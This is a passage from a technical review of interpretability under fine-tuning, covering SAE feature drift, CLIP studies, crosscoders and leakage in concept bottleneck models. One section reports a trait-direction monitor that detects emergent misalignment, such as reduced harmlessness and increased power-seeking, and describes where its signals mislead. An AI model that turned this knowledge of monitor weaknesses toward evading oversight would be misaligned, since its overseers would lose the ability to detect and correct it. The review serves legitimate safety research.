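Over 93% of the features were "weakly aligned" with the original model at every layer and rank in the paper's table. Prasanth K ran the change in activation through the original SAE and counted a feature as weakly aligned if it was active for the change but not for the original activation. The figure is easy to misread because all of these features belong to the original dictionary. Suppose a request for weapons did not activate the refusal feature before fine-tuning, and the adapter now adds exactly the refusal direction. The refusal feature would count as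 weakly aligned, although the original dictionary describes the change perfectly.

Comparing the directions themselves is closer to what we want to know. For each feature in a new SAE, Prasanth K found the most similar decoder direction in the original SAE. The average cosine was only about 0.07, and more than 99% of the new features had no match above 0.3. This is hardly better than chance, since the best match among 16,384 random vectors in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. Prasanth K describes 0.07 as slightly above the random value of about 0, but that is the expected cosine with a single random vector, not the best of 16,384.

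That could mean that adapters write in directions for which the original dictionary has no features. It could also mean that most of the new SAE's 16,384 features barely moved from their random starting values, which is quite possible for an SAE trained on the differences from 2,000 prompts. Korznikov and colleagues suspected something similar of other SAEs. The main subspaces of the two dictionaries were somewhat closer than chance, with an average principal angle of 73.7°, compared with about 77° for two random subspaces of that size.

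The dictionaries differed more clearly in reconstruction error. On differences that neither had seen, the new SAEs' error was 0.34 to 0.65 times the size of the difference, compared with 1.13 to 2.46 times for the original SAEs. But the original SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is much smaller and unlike their training inputs. Their bias terms alone could cause a large error. Consistent with this, their relative error was highest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest.

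So an auditor should not trust the labels produced by running an adapter's changes through the original SAE. These numbers don't show whether the adapter has learned concepts that the original model lacked.

### Directions for character traits

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks it using directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

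To find the honesty direction, they gave the original model some instructions that called for honesty and others that called for dishonesty. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled to length 1. They then kept all seven directions fixed while fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. Every 10 steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

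One axis explained 78.6% of the variation across 48 training runs, and movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The researchers also trained a monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. On datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions instead, and 36.9% when it used directions for qualities such as humor and formality.

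This is good evidence that directions from the original model still carry relevant information after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the "harmlessness" direction still represents harmlessness. The monitor learned from other fine-tuned models which movements go with bad behavior, so a direction could help it regardless of its label. The most useful traits also differed from one model to the next, and Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven directions as a joint coordinate system, not as separate probes for each trait.

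The models sometimes moved along the directions without a change in behavior. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama and Qwen on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. With harmless answers, the models moved 72% and 65% as far as with dangerous ones, but fewer than 0.5% of their answers were misaligned. Anyone judging by distance alone would have wrongly concluded that the models had become less harmless.

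The measurements also do not show whether the directions themselves rotated during fine-tuning. To check this for honesty, researchers would have to extract the honesty direction again from the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original.

### Opposite results on CLIP

Studies of drift disagree most sharply about CLIP. Before proposing a way to limit drift, Morelli and colleagues measured how standard fine-tuning changes CLIP. They trained an SAE on the final image embeddings, which CLIP compares with text, and then fine-tuned the image encoder to classify ImageNet photographs. CKA with the original model fell to 0.40, FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, and feature overlap fell to 19%. Since the SAE uses 16 features per image, only about three typically stayed active. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the basis of the representation, not just the strength of its features.

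Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, conclude nearly the opposite, that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of meaningful directions. They studied the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the parts that move information between regions of an image. For each head, they multiplied the value and output matrices and split the product into singular vectors. Each pair of singular vectors has a direction the head reads, a direction it writes, and a singular value for the strength of the connection. They described the written directions in words, one of them as a mixture of "pink red", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. The written directions were "remarkably stable" after fine-tuning.

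The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Morelli and colleagues | Gentile and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
| What training could change | The whole image encoder | Value and output matrices in the last 4 of 24 layers |
| Training data | All of ImageNet | Flowers, pets or birds |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 10 |
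| What they compared | Final activations | Attention weights |

The learning rate alone can't explain the conflicting results, because it was ten times higher in the experiment that found stability. But the ImageNet run took enough extra steps to more than offset its lower rate. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten passes at the stated batch size of 32 take about 400,000 steps. The bird dataset, the largest of the other three, has about 6,000 training images in its usual split, so ten passes at a batch size of 64 take about 940 steps. Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move a total of about 2 in the ImageNet run, allowing for the falling learning rate, and about 0.1 in the bird run.

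The restriction to a few matrices matters too. In the experiment by Gentile and colleagues, the first 20 layers couldn't change, so the input to the block of four layers after them stayed the same. In the ImageNet run, small changes in every layer could add up by the final embedding. Morelli and colleagues looked only at that embedding, which is also the one the classification loss acts on most directly. In Chopra's language models, too, the drift was greatest in the latest of the three layers.

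Comparing weights with activations probably accounts for another part of the gap. The similarity score that Gentile and colleagues use weights each pair of matching vectors by their singular values. If a head writes in two directions, with strengths 10 and 3, and training replaces the weaker one with something unrelated, the score is still 0.996. Their analysis of the weight changes shows that training did add something new. Most of the main directions in the difference between the old and new weights matched the subject of the training data, with descriptions like "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset.

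Weights can also stay fairly close to their starting values even when the activations drift a lot. Morelli and colleagues report that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, an existing method called WiSE-FT, gives a model with a CKA of 0.83 and slightly better ImageNet accuracy than the fine-tuned model. That would be surprising if the two sets of weights had little in common.

The results most likely differ both because the ImageNet run was far longer and changed far more of the model, and because the measures that Morelli and colleagues used are more sensitive to drift. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Someone could find out with fairly little work by applying the singular-vector comparison to the ImageNet model and an SAE to the bird model.

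Neither result can be assumed to hold for an adapter. Briefly training a few matrices may leave most labels usable, but features can change even where the weights stay stable, since the inputs to those weights may have changed.

### Lost concepts and moved concepts

When an old SAE dictionary no longer fits the model's activations, the model may have lost the concepts or moved them to directions that the dictionary doesn't contain. For example, if the direction for "ladder" changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the old SAE no longer detects it, but the model may still recognize ladders as well as before.

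CKA can help a little because it ignores a rotation of the whole space, so a value of 0.40 means that CLIP's embeddings did not merely rotate together. But as the example with ten concepts shows, CKA can fall that far when one concept grows stronger, and a mixture of rotation and rescaling could produce both the low CKA and the high FVU without destroying anything. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies a similar pair of measures to a language model's representations of people, places and other entities. The first is how far the representations move, and the second is how much the distances between them change. Both rose under ordinary fine-tuning, so the representations did not simply all shift together.

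There is some evidence that CLIP keeps usable directions for many concepts. Morelli and colleagues give results for four other datasets, where images are classified by comparing their embeddings with the original text embeddings. Accuracy averaged 86.7% before ImageNet training and 83.1% after. If all concepts had moved to arbitrary new places, the old text directions would have been nearly useless. However, the 83.1% comes from an earlier paper's training run, so that model may have drifted more or less than the one with the FVU of 1.28.

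Two SAEs can differ a lot even when the model hasn't changed, which makes it hard to find moved concepts by training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random seeds by how well the features of one reproduce a graph of influences among the features of the other, with 1 as a perfect score. Pairing each feature with a single counterpart gave 0.22, while describing each feature as a combination of up to 32 counterparts gave 0.57. Poor one-to-one matches after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of change, unless they are worse than the matches between two SAEs trained on the same model.

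Naghashyar and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the new dictionary from the old one. They took SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on LLaVA-More, a version of the same model trained to process images. Each feature kept its position in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its decoder direction had turned.

When they trained only on the text part of the input, the directions stayed closely aligned with the old ones in every layer, and the average FVU was 0.005. When they trained on the image part, many directions turned sharply in the early layers and aligned with the old ones only in later layers, with an average FVU of 0.037. SAEs that started from random values did worst, at 0.050, although they had as much data as any other version. Starting from the old dictionary evidently helped. For text, the simplest reading is that the concepts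 were still there and had not moved much.

But the text-only SAEs were trained on 3.2 million tokens and the image-only ones on 28.4 million, so the text-only features also had less opportunity to turn. A dictionary that starts from the old one is itself a case of interpretable initialization, so feature 500, for example, might have a new meaning after training and still carry its old label. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore looked for new interpretations of the features that had turned most and responded to images, about 5% of the total. Some of these now responded to questions about where objects were.

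Over a longer period, directions can move without losing their meaning. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) follows SAE features through a language model's pretraining and finds that their directions kept drifting after the features had acquired a recognizable meaning, and settled only late in training. The large angles in SAILS, which average 41° or more, could in principle have a similar explanation, but confirming it would require new labels for the final columns.

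Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, set up the distinction between lost and moved concepts more formally. A feature can fade, meaning that its vector shrinks, or it can come to overlap with other features. Both make it harder to recover from the activation:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)².

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature i, and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i. Cᵢ is 1 if the feature overlaps with no other and falls towards 0 as the overlap grows. If φᵢ only rotates and Cᵢ stays at 1, later layers may read the feature along the wrong direction, but realigning those layers would recover the feature.

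They tested this on an image model trained to distinguish five pairs of classes, one pair at a time. To track the features, they used a crosscoder, an SAE that learns a shared list of features for several models and gives each feature its own decoder direction in each model. For every earlier pair of classes, they then built a new classifier that detected the most important features using their current directions. If the features had only moved, accuracy should have recovered. It did for the first pair but hardly at all for the others, which points mainly to fading.

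The experiment is small, and Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their classifier also combined only five features with fixed weights, so a classifier trained from scratch might have recovered more. Their theory may be more useful for predicting which labels are at risk. In a simplified model, a feature that is never active on the new data gets no gradient, so only weight decay changes it. The features most likely to change are those that are active on the new data but relate differently to the right answer than before. In a safety adapter, "refusal" is active throughout training, almost by design, so its label may be at risk.

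### Reinforcement learning

Most of this work studies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Much less work covers reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their trait directions would behave the same way in reinforcement learning.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare the two kinds of training. For each feature, it compares the length of the decoder direction in the fine-tuned model with its length in the base model. A relative length near 0.5 means that the feature is about equally strong in both. Under both kinds of training, most features were close to 0.5 and few were specific to one model, but those few followed quite different patterns depending on the kind of training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026)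 also treats a value near 0.5 as a sign of shared structure. But two directions of the same length can point different ways, so a "shared" feature's direction may have changed during fine-tuning. The angle between its two decoder directions would show whether it had.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps one SAE fixed through training and records how much each feature's average value changes. A rise could mean that the model uses the old concept more, or that something else now activates the same feature. To check what a feature responds to, the paper looks at the words in the generated text on which it is most active. This helps separate features for formatting, such as line breaks and the markers around formulas, from features for the content of the problem, without relying on the original labels alone.

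## Leakage in concept bottleneck models

SAE features have no ground-truth labels, so when a feature called "refusal" changes during fine-tuning, researchers have to judge from examples whether the name still fits. Concept bottleneck models are easier to check because annotators have labeled each concept in the training images. Researchers can compare a unit called "has wings" with the wing labels and measure how much information its value carries beyond them. This extra information is called leakage, and a unit can have a lot of it even when it predicts its own concept perfectly.

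### How the task loss reaches the concepts

Independent, sequential and joint training differ in how easily extra information gets from g, which predicts the concepts, to f, which predicts the answer.

In independent training, f learns from the annotators' values, which are usually 0 or 1. It isn't trained on scores such as 0.80 and 0.95, so it can't learn what the difference between them might indicate.

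In sequential training, f learns from g's actual scores. The task loss can't change those scores, but it can train f to use any information they happen to contain.

In joint training, the task loss reaches g as well. The gradient for a concept's score ĉ is

∂(task loss)/∂ĉ + λ × ∂(concept loss)/∂ĉ,

so each step moves the score partly towards the annotation and partly towards whatever value helps f. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training becomes ordinary training as λ approaches 0 and sequential training as λ becomes very large.

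On the bird images, joint training with λ = 0.01 got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The concept errors were almost the same, at 3.1% for joint and 3.4% for sequential training. Koh and colleagues attribute the lower species error to joint training's freedom to modify the concepts, but the concept error doesn't show how the concepts changed.

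### A unit that is right about wings

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the right answer to the task. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the answer than the concept does:

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

Leakage between concepts means that the score for concept i reveals more about concept j than the true value of i does:

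I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of ravens and gulls, and the model gives every raven a "has wings" score of 0.80 and every gull a score of 0.95. All the birds have wings and all the scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. The true concept has the same value for every bird, so it carries 0 bits about the species. The score carries 1 bit, which is enough for f to predict the species perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.875. If the dataset also has a concept "has white feathers" that is true of every gull and no raven, the "has wings" score carries 1 bit about that too.

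Now suppose a user sets "has wings" to 1, which is correct for every bird. Since 1 is above 0.875, f classifies them all as gulls, and the correction lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Joint training favors such scores because they can lower the total loss. The usual concept loss for a present concept is −ln ĉ, which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.22 for a score of 0.80. Compared with giving both species 0.95, the lower score for ravens adds 0.086 to the average concept loss. Telling the species apart can reduce the task loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69, so leakage can lower the total loss for any λ below about 8. Scores of 0.94 and 0.95 would carry the same 1 bit and could lower the total loss for any λ up to about 130, as long as f can learn to separate them. Raising λ narrows the gap between the scores but doesn't necessarily close it. With λ = 0, as in free training, the gap adds nothing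 to the total loss.

### The experiments of 2021

The first clear demonstrations are from 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went back to the knee x-rays and trained CBMs with only one of the ten clinical concepts each. A single concept should be a poor guide to the severity of arthritis. They compared each CBM with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. These predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80 on the severity scale, while the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The best joint model did almost as well as one with all ten concepts (0.42), even though the true value of its concept gave an error of 0.80, so it must have predicted severity mostly from other information.

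In Margeloiu and colleagues' results, the sequential models had a lower error than the true concepts for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and tied on the other. The standard deviations were all below 0.01, so the scores seem to have held extra information even without any task gradient in g. Margeloiu and colleagues nevertheless considered the sequential models about as good as the true concepts, and so free of leakage.

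Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. This happened with independent training too. One likely reason is that every member of a species has the same concept values in the bird dataset, so g can predict the wing pattern correctly by recognizing the species from any part of the body. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the errors.

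Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that sequential training leaks. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and their only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so f should have done no better than a coin toss, but its accuracy was 69%.

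This happens because a concept score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the scores partly separate odd from even. Nobody trained the scores to do this, and Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with concepts defined at random. How much information leaks also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of their tests, accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts, 95.9% with the model's unbounded scores, and 89.5% with scores restricted to between 0 and 1.

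They also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, and asked whether at least two were positive. The joint CBM had units for "x is positive" and "y is positive" but none for z. Knowing the first two concepts settles the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so the true values allow at most 75% accuracy. The CBM's accuracy was above 90% for every λ of 0.1 or less. Both units had taken on information about z, and each could predict its sign with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

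Mahinpei and colleagues tried to remedy the leakage by adding a spare unit for the missing concept, but the spare unit did not reliably capture z, and the two named units still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. This is discouraging for the adapter with two named directions and fourteen unnamed ones, because training may not put new information in the unnamed directions even though they have room for it.

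### Same accuracy, different leakage

Later researchers looked for ways to put a number on leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two definitions into scores. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. It is 0 if the unit reveals no more than its concept, and the "has wings" unit above gets the maximum of 1. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. It compares the mutual information between two learned scores with that between the two true concepts, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1.

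Parisini and colleagues then looked for pairs of models that ordinary evaluation doesn't distinguish. The datasets in the table are a version of the three-number task and two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes. "Soft" models pass on scores between 0 and 1, and "logit" models pass on unbounded numbers. For the last column, the researchers set every concept to its true value and compared the model's accuracy with that of a new f trained on true concept values.

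| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Three numbers | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

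The last model got every concept and every answer right to the reported precision, but when given the true concepts it gave wrong answers about two thirds of the time, which is the raven problem in a trained network. The new scores identified the leakier model in all three pairs. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also clearly positive for independently trained models with strictly binary concepts, which have no leakage by construction.

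If a model performs worse when given the true concepts, that is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule leakage out. Parisini and colleagues stress this asymmetry, which matters for the arguments in favor of leakage below.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a somewhat different quantity,

I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

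which is what the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts. The two measures can disagree. Suppose four equally common species differ in size and color, and a unit called "large" actually tracks color. The true size and the unit's score both carry 1 bit about the species, so CTL is 0. Once the size is known, though, the score still adds 1 bit. In the other direction, if "has wings" encodes white feathers and "has white feathers" is also a named concept, someone who knows all the concepts learns nothing new from the score, so the conditional measure is 0. CTL would still show that "has wings" is misleading. It would make sense to report both.

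To estimate the conditional measure, Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the scores. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. They tested it on artificial data with up to 10,000 examples, setting the leakage to 30 different levels. The estimate usually fell as the true leakage fell, but it depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although mutual information can't be negative. A classifier that is too weak to use the extra information will also miss leakage that a stronger f could exploit, so a low estimate is weak evidence of low leakage unless the classifier is good.

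### Changing the weight of the concept loss

λ sets how strongly training keeps each unit matched to its named concept, so experiments that vary λ come closest to testing what would happen without that constraint. Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with low, intermediate and high values of λ, and found that leakage fell as λ rose. Makonnen and colleagues saw the same trend in a preliminary experiment on artificial data.

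Leakage didn't fall to zero, however, but reached a minimum that was higher in logit models than in soft ones. When λ was raised further, only three of five training runs on the three-number task got above 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50, and leakage in soft models on 3dshapes rose well above its minimum again. The remaining leakage fits both explanations given earlier: narrow gaps between scores are penalized very little, and even a g that learns from concepts alone produces scores that f can exploit.

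Parisini and colleagues identify other causes that a higher λ does not fully remove:

- The concept representation holds more than the concept needs. An unbounded number, or a whole vector, has more room for extra information than a yes or no.
- The list of concepts is incomplete. After the researchers removed some of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- f is too simple for the task. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear f can't compute, training can get g to compute it and store the result in the scores. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

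They illustrate the second cause with a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Training may store this information in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's estimate of whether the cancer has spread, and would have no way of noticing.

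All these runs kept λ fixed. A closer test of interpretable initialization would first train g on the concepts, then set λ to 0 and measure leakage at intervals. Still, the fixed-λ runs show which way the task loss pushes. In the 3dshapes model with λ = 0.01, the weak concept loss kept concept accuracy at 100% but did not keep the scores usable as concepts. If someone removed the concept loss from a trained CBM, the scores' exact values would probably lose their meaning before the scores stopped matching their concept names. Moving the ravens from 0.95 to 0.80 would help the task and leave concept accuracy perfect, so monitoring only concept accuracy would miss the change.

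### When a foundation model supplies the labels

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer CBMs get their labels from CLIP and similar models. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these CBMs with the same concepts. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in a drawn scene, predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph, and identify the species in the bird images.

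Their leakage measure starts with the concepts that are least related to the answer. If a classifier does better with the model's scores for these concepts than with their true values, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. They repeat the comparison as they add concepts one at a time, then average the differences in performance and scale the result so that the maximum is 1. F1 measures how well the model does the task.

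| Source of the concept labels | Shapes: F1 | Shapes: leakage | Faces: F1 | Faces: leakage | Birds: F1 | Birds: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, asked about each concept | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| CLIP scores, used directly (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| CLIP scores, used to train g (LF-CBM) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
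| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

How human labels affect leakage depends on the dataset. They gave the least leakage on faces and the most on birds. On shapes, two models leaked less than the human-labeled one, but they could hardly do the task, so they had little information to leak.

LaBo is the most relevant case for initialization because it doesn't train g. It measures how well an image matches the text for each concept and passes those scores straight to f. The concept scores can't drift, yet their leakage on shapes was 0.81, the highest of any model. The labels can still be misleading, as they can in an adapter whose directions are frozen. Here the reason is that a trained f may use parts of a score that are unrelated to its name.

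The low leakage on birds is less reassuring than it looks. LF-CBM identified species almost as well as the human-labeled model (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept score was 0.25 against 0.91. Its units evidently carried a lot of information about the species without matching their concepts. The measure counts leakage only when the scores beat the true concepts, and the 112 true concepts identify the bird species completely, so there was little room to beat them. This is like the unit called "large" that tracks color. (The concept scores are supposed to be average AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5, so values as low as 0.25 are odd. They are probably safer for ranking the models than for judging any one of them.)

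The quality of the labels matters too. Debole and colleagues compared the automatic labels with the human ones. On birds, Grounding DINO averaged 97% precision and 90% recall, but on shapes the highest precision was only 32%, from CLIP. A unit trained on CLIP's shape labels would be a poor detector of its concept even without leakage.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field has drawn the wrong conclusion from these results. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability. The model therefore has to get the missing information some other way, which is leakage by the usual definition. So the useful question is what kind of leakage a model has.

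The proposal is a category called benign leakage. Assume that the representation of each concept consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Let X be the input and R all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C). The remainders hold everything in the input that helps with the task and that the concepts leave out.
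- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i stands for all concepts other than i. Given everything else in the bottleneck, the overwritable part adds as much about the answer as the true concept would.

In the raven and gull example, a benign model would give every bird a "has wings" score of 1 and record the species in an unnamed unit r. The "has wings" score would be accurate, setting it to 1 would do no harm, and the model would always predict the right species, although "has wings" would contribute nothing to the prediction.

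The same ideal model would score very badly on a measure proposed by Makonnen and colleagues. They suggest dividing their leakage measure by I(Y;X | C), so that 1 means the most leakage possible. A model that meets the sufficiency condition would score about 1, so the property treated as ideal in the other paper counts as leakage in theirs.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the ordinary task loss, but computed after overwriting every concept unit with its true value:

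L_int = average task loss of f(g(x | C := c)).

With the concepts set by hand, f receives C and R. If f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower this minimum only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. In the bird example, species information stored in the "has wings" score is lost whenever training overwrites that score, so storing that information in r instead lowers the loss. Training did not create this incentive for the spare unit of Mahinpei and colleagues.

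The derivation assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization arises because gradient descent favors simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit that holds its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. The experiments give this hypothesis some support.

### Results with an incomplete set of concepts

The main experiments use the bird images with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Some leaky models still became more accurate as the researcher set more concepts to their true values. Others barely improved, although they had improved at least somewhat with all 112 concepts. Adding L_int restored the improvement in every type of model tested, so leakage doesn't have to make interventions ineffective.

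The most detailed comparison is between a non-leaky CBM, trained independently, and a leaky one that had 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones and was trained with L_int at a weight of 5. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.90% for the non-leaky model and 93.65% for the leaky one. The leaky model had higher task accuracy (73.31% versus 47.61%) and gained more from interventions.

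Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models use the concepts in similar ways. In both, f is linear, so each species has one weight for every unit. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five units with the largest weights for a species. Two non-leaky models with different random seeds shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The overlap of 4.31 is striking because the leaky model could have given its largest weights to any of 522 units. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the first model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the second should not.

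The experiments with other datasets mostly agree. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, L_int made some CBMs without extra units more accurate than the non-leaky model, but their accuracy fell as the researcher set concepts by hand, which overwrites the leaked information in these models. On SUN, a scene dataset with only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed activations during training to keep the model from memorizing images through them.

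### Where the extra accuracy comes from

These results are good evidence that a person can correct a leaky model through its named concepts, but much weaker evidence that those concepts explain what the model does.

The leaky model is 25.7 percentage points more accurate. Some of that gap could have a cause other than leakage, because the non-leaky f was trained on true concept values and then received g's imperfect predictions. But the leaky model with several concepts set correctly also beat the non-leaky model with all 22 set correctly. The non-leaky model then had no concept errors left, so the leaky model's advantage must come from information outside the named concepts, which the 500 unnamed units can supply.

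We also can't tell from the shared weights how much the output depends on the named units. Suppose five named units have a weight of 1 each, 500 unnamed units have a weight of 0.1 each, and all the activations are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The named units' total contribution then has a standard deviation of √5 × 1 = 2.24, and the unnamed units' total has one of √500 × 0.1 = 2.24. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, but the unnamed units account for half of the output's variance. A more direct test would be to swap only the unnamed activations between images and measure how much accuracy falls.

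The interventions have a similar weakness as evidence, because L_int trains the model to do well when someone sets its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose the weight of L_int based on how well the model responded to interventions on validation data. The good results on new images show that this training worked, but not that each unit represents only the concept it is named after.

Parisini and colleagues found an example in concept embedding models, a popular type that Espinosa Zarlenga cites as both leaky and easy to correct. For each concept, these models compute two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects one of them. On the bird images, the vector for the correct value contained more information about the species than the vector for the wrong value. When a user corrects "has wings", the model therefore also gets more information about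 the species, and accuracy rises partly for reasons unrelated to wings. The same effect appeared on the three-number task but not on the other three datasets.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies to worries of this kind that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. An incomplete list can't fully explain why an answer is correct, but it can fully explain why a non-leaky model gave that answer. A non-leaky f computes its output only from the 22 concept predictions, so they account for all of its output, including its many mistakes. In the leaky model, they account for an unknown share. A birdwatcher who wants help with identification should probably prefer the leaky model, but an auditor who needs to rule out a hidden reason for a decision can do so only with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts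 that leakage may make interventions fail when the data change and may help a model exploit misleading correlations, but treats exploiting such correlations as a general problem of neural networks.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to limit what each unit can hold. Its "minimal" CBMs predict the concept from the unit, as usual, but are also trained to predict the unit's value from the true concept. If "has wings" is 0.80 for ravens and 0.95 for gulls, the best single prediction for a winged bird is about 0.875, which is off by about 0.075 for both species. Giving both species the same score removes both this error and the leakage.

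Another experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga, directly relevant to initialization, used an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer, then trained the network on the task loss plus L_int, which overwrites those neurons with the true concept values. After training, setting the neurons by hand improved the network's answers. The neurons' own activations had also come to predict their concepts, with an average AUC of 80.79%, although the loss did not directly train them to do so.

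Those neurons had no meaning when the researcher chose them. They acquired one because the training procedure supplied the true concept values throughout, so training was constrained even without a concept loss. The 3dshapes model with λ = 0.01 is almost the reverse case. Its units had named concepts and a concept loss from the first step, but setting them to the correct values made its answers much worse.

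## Training that holds the meaning in place

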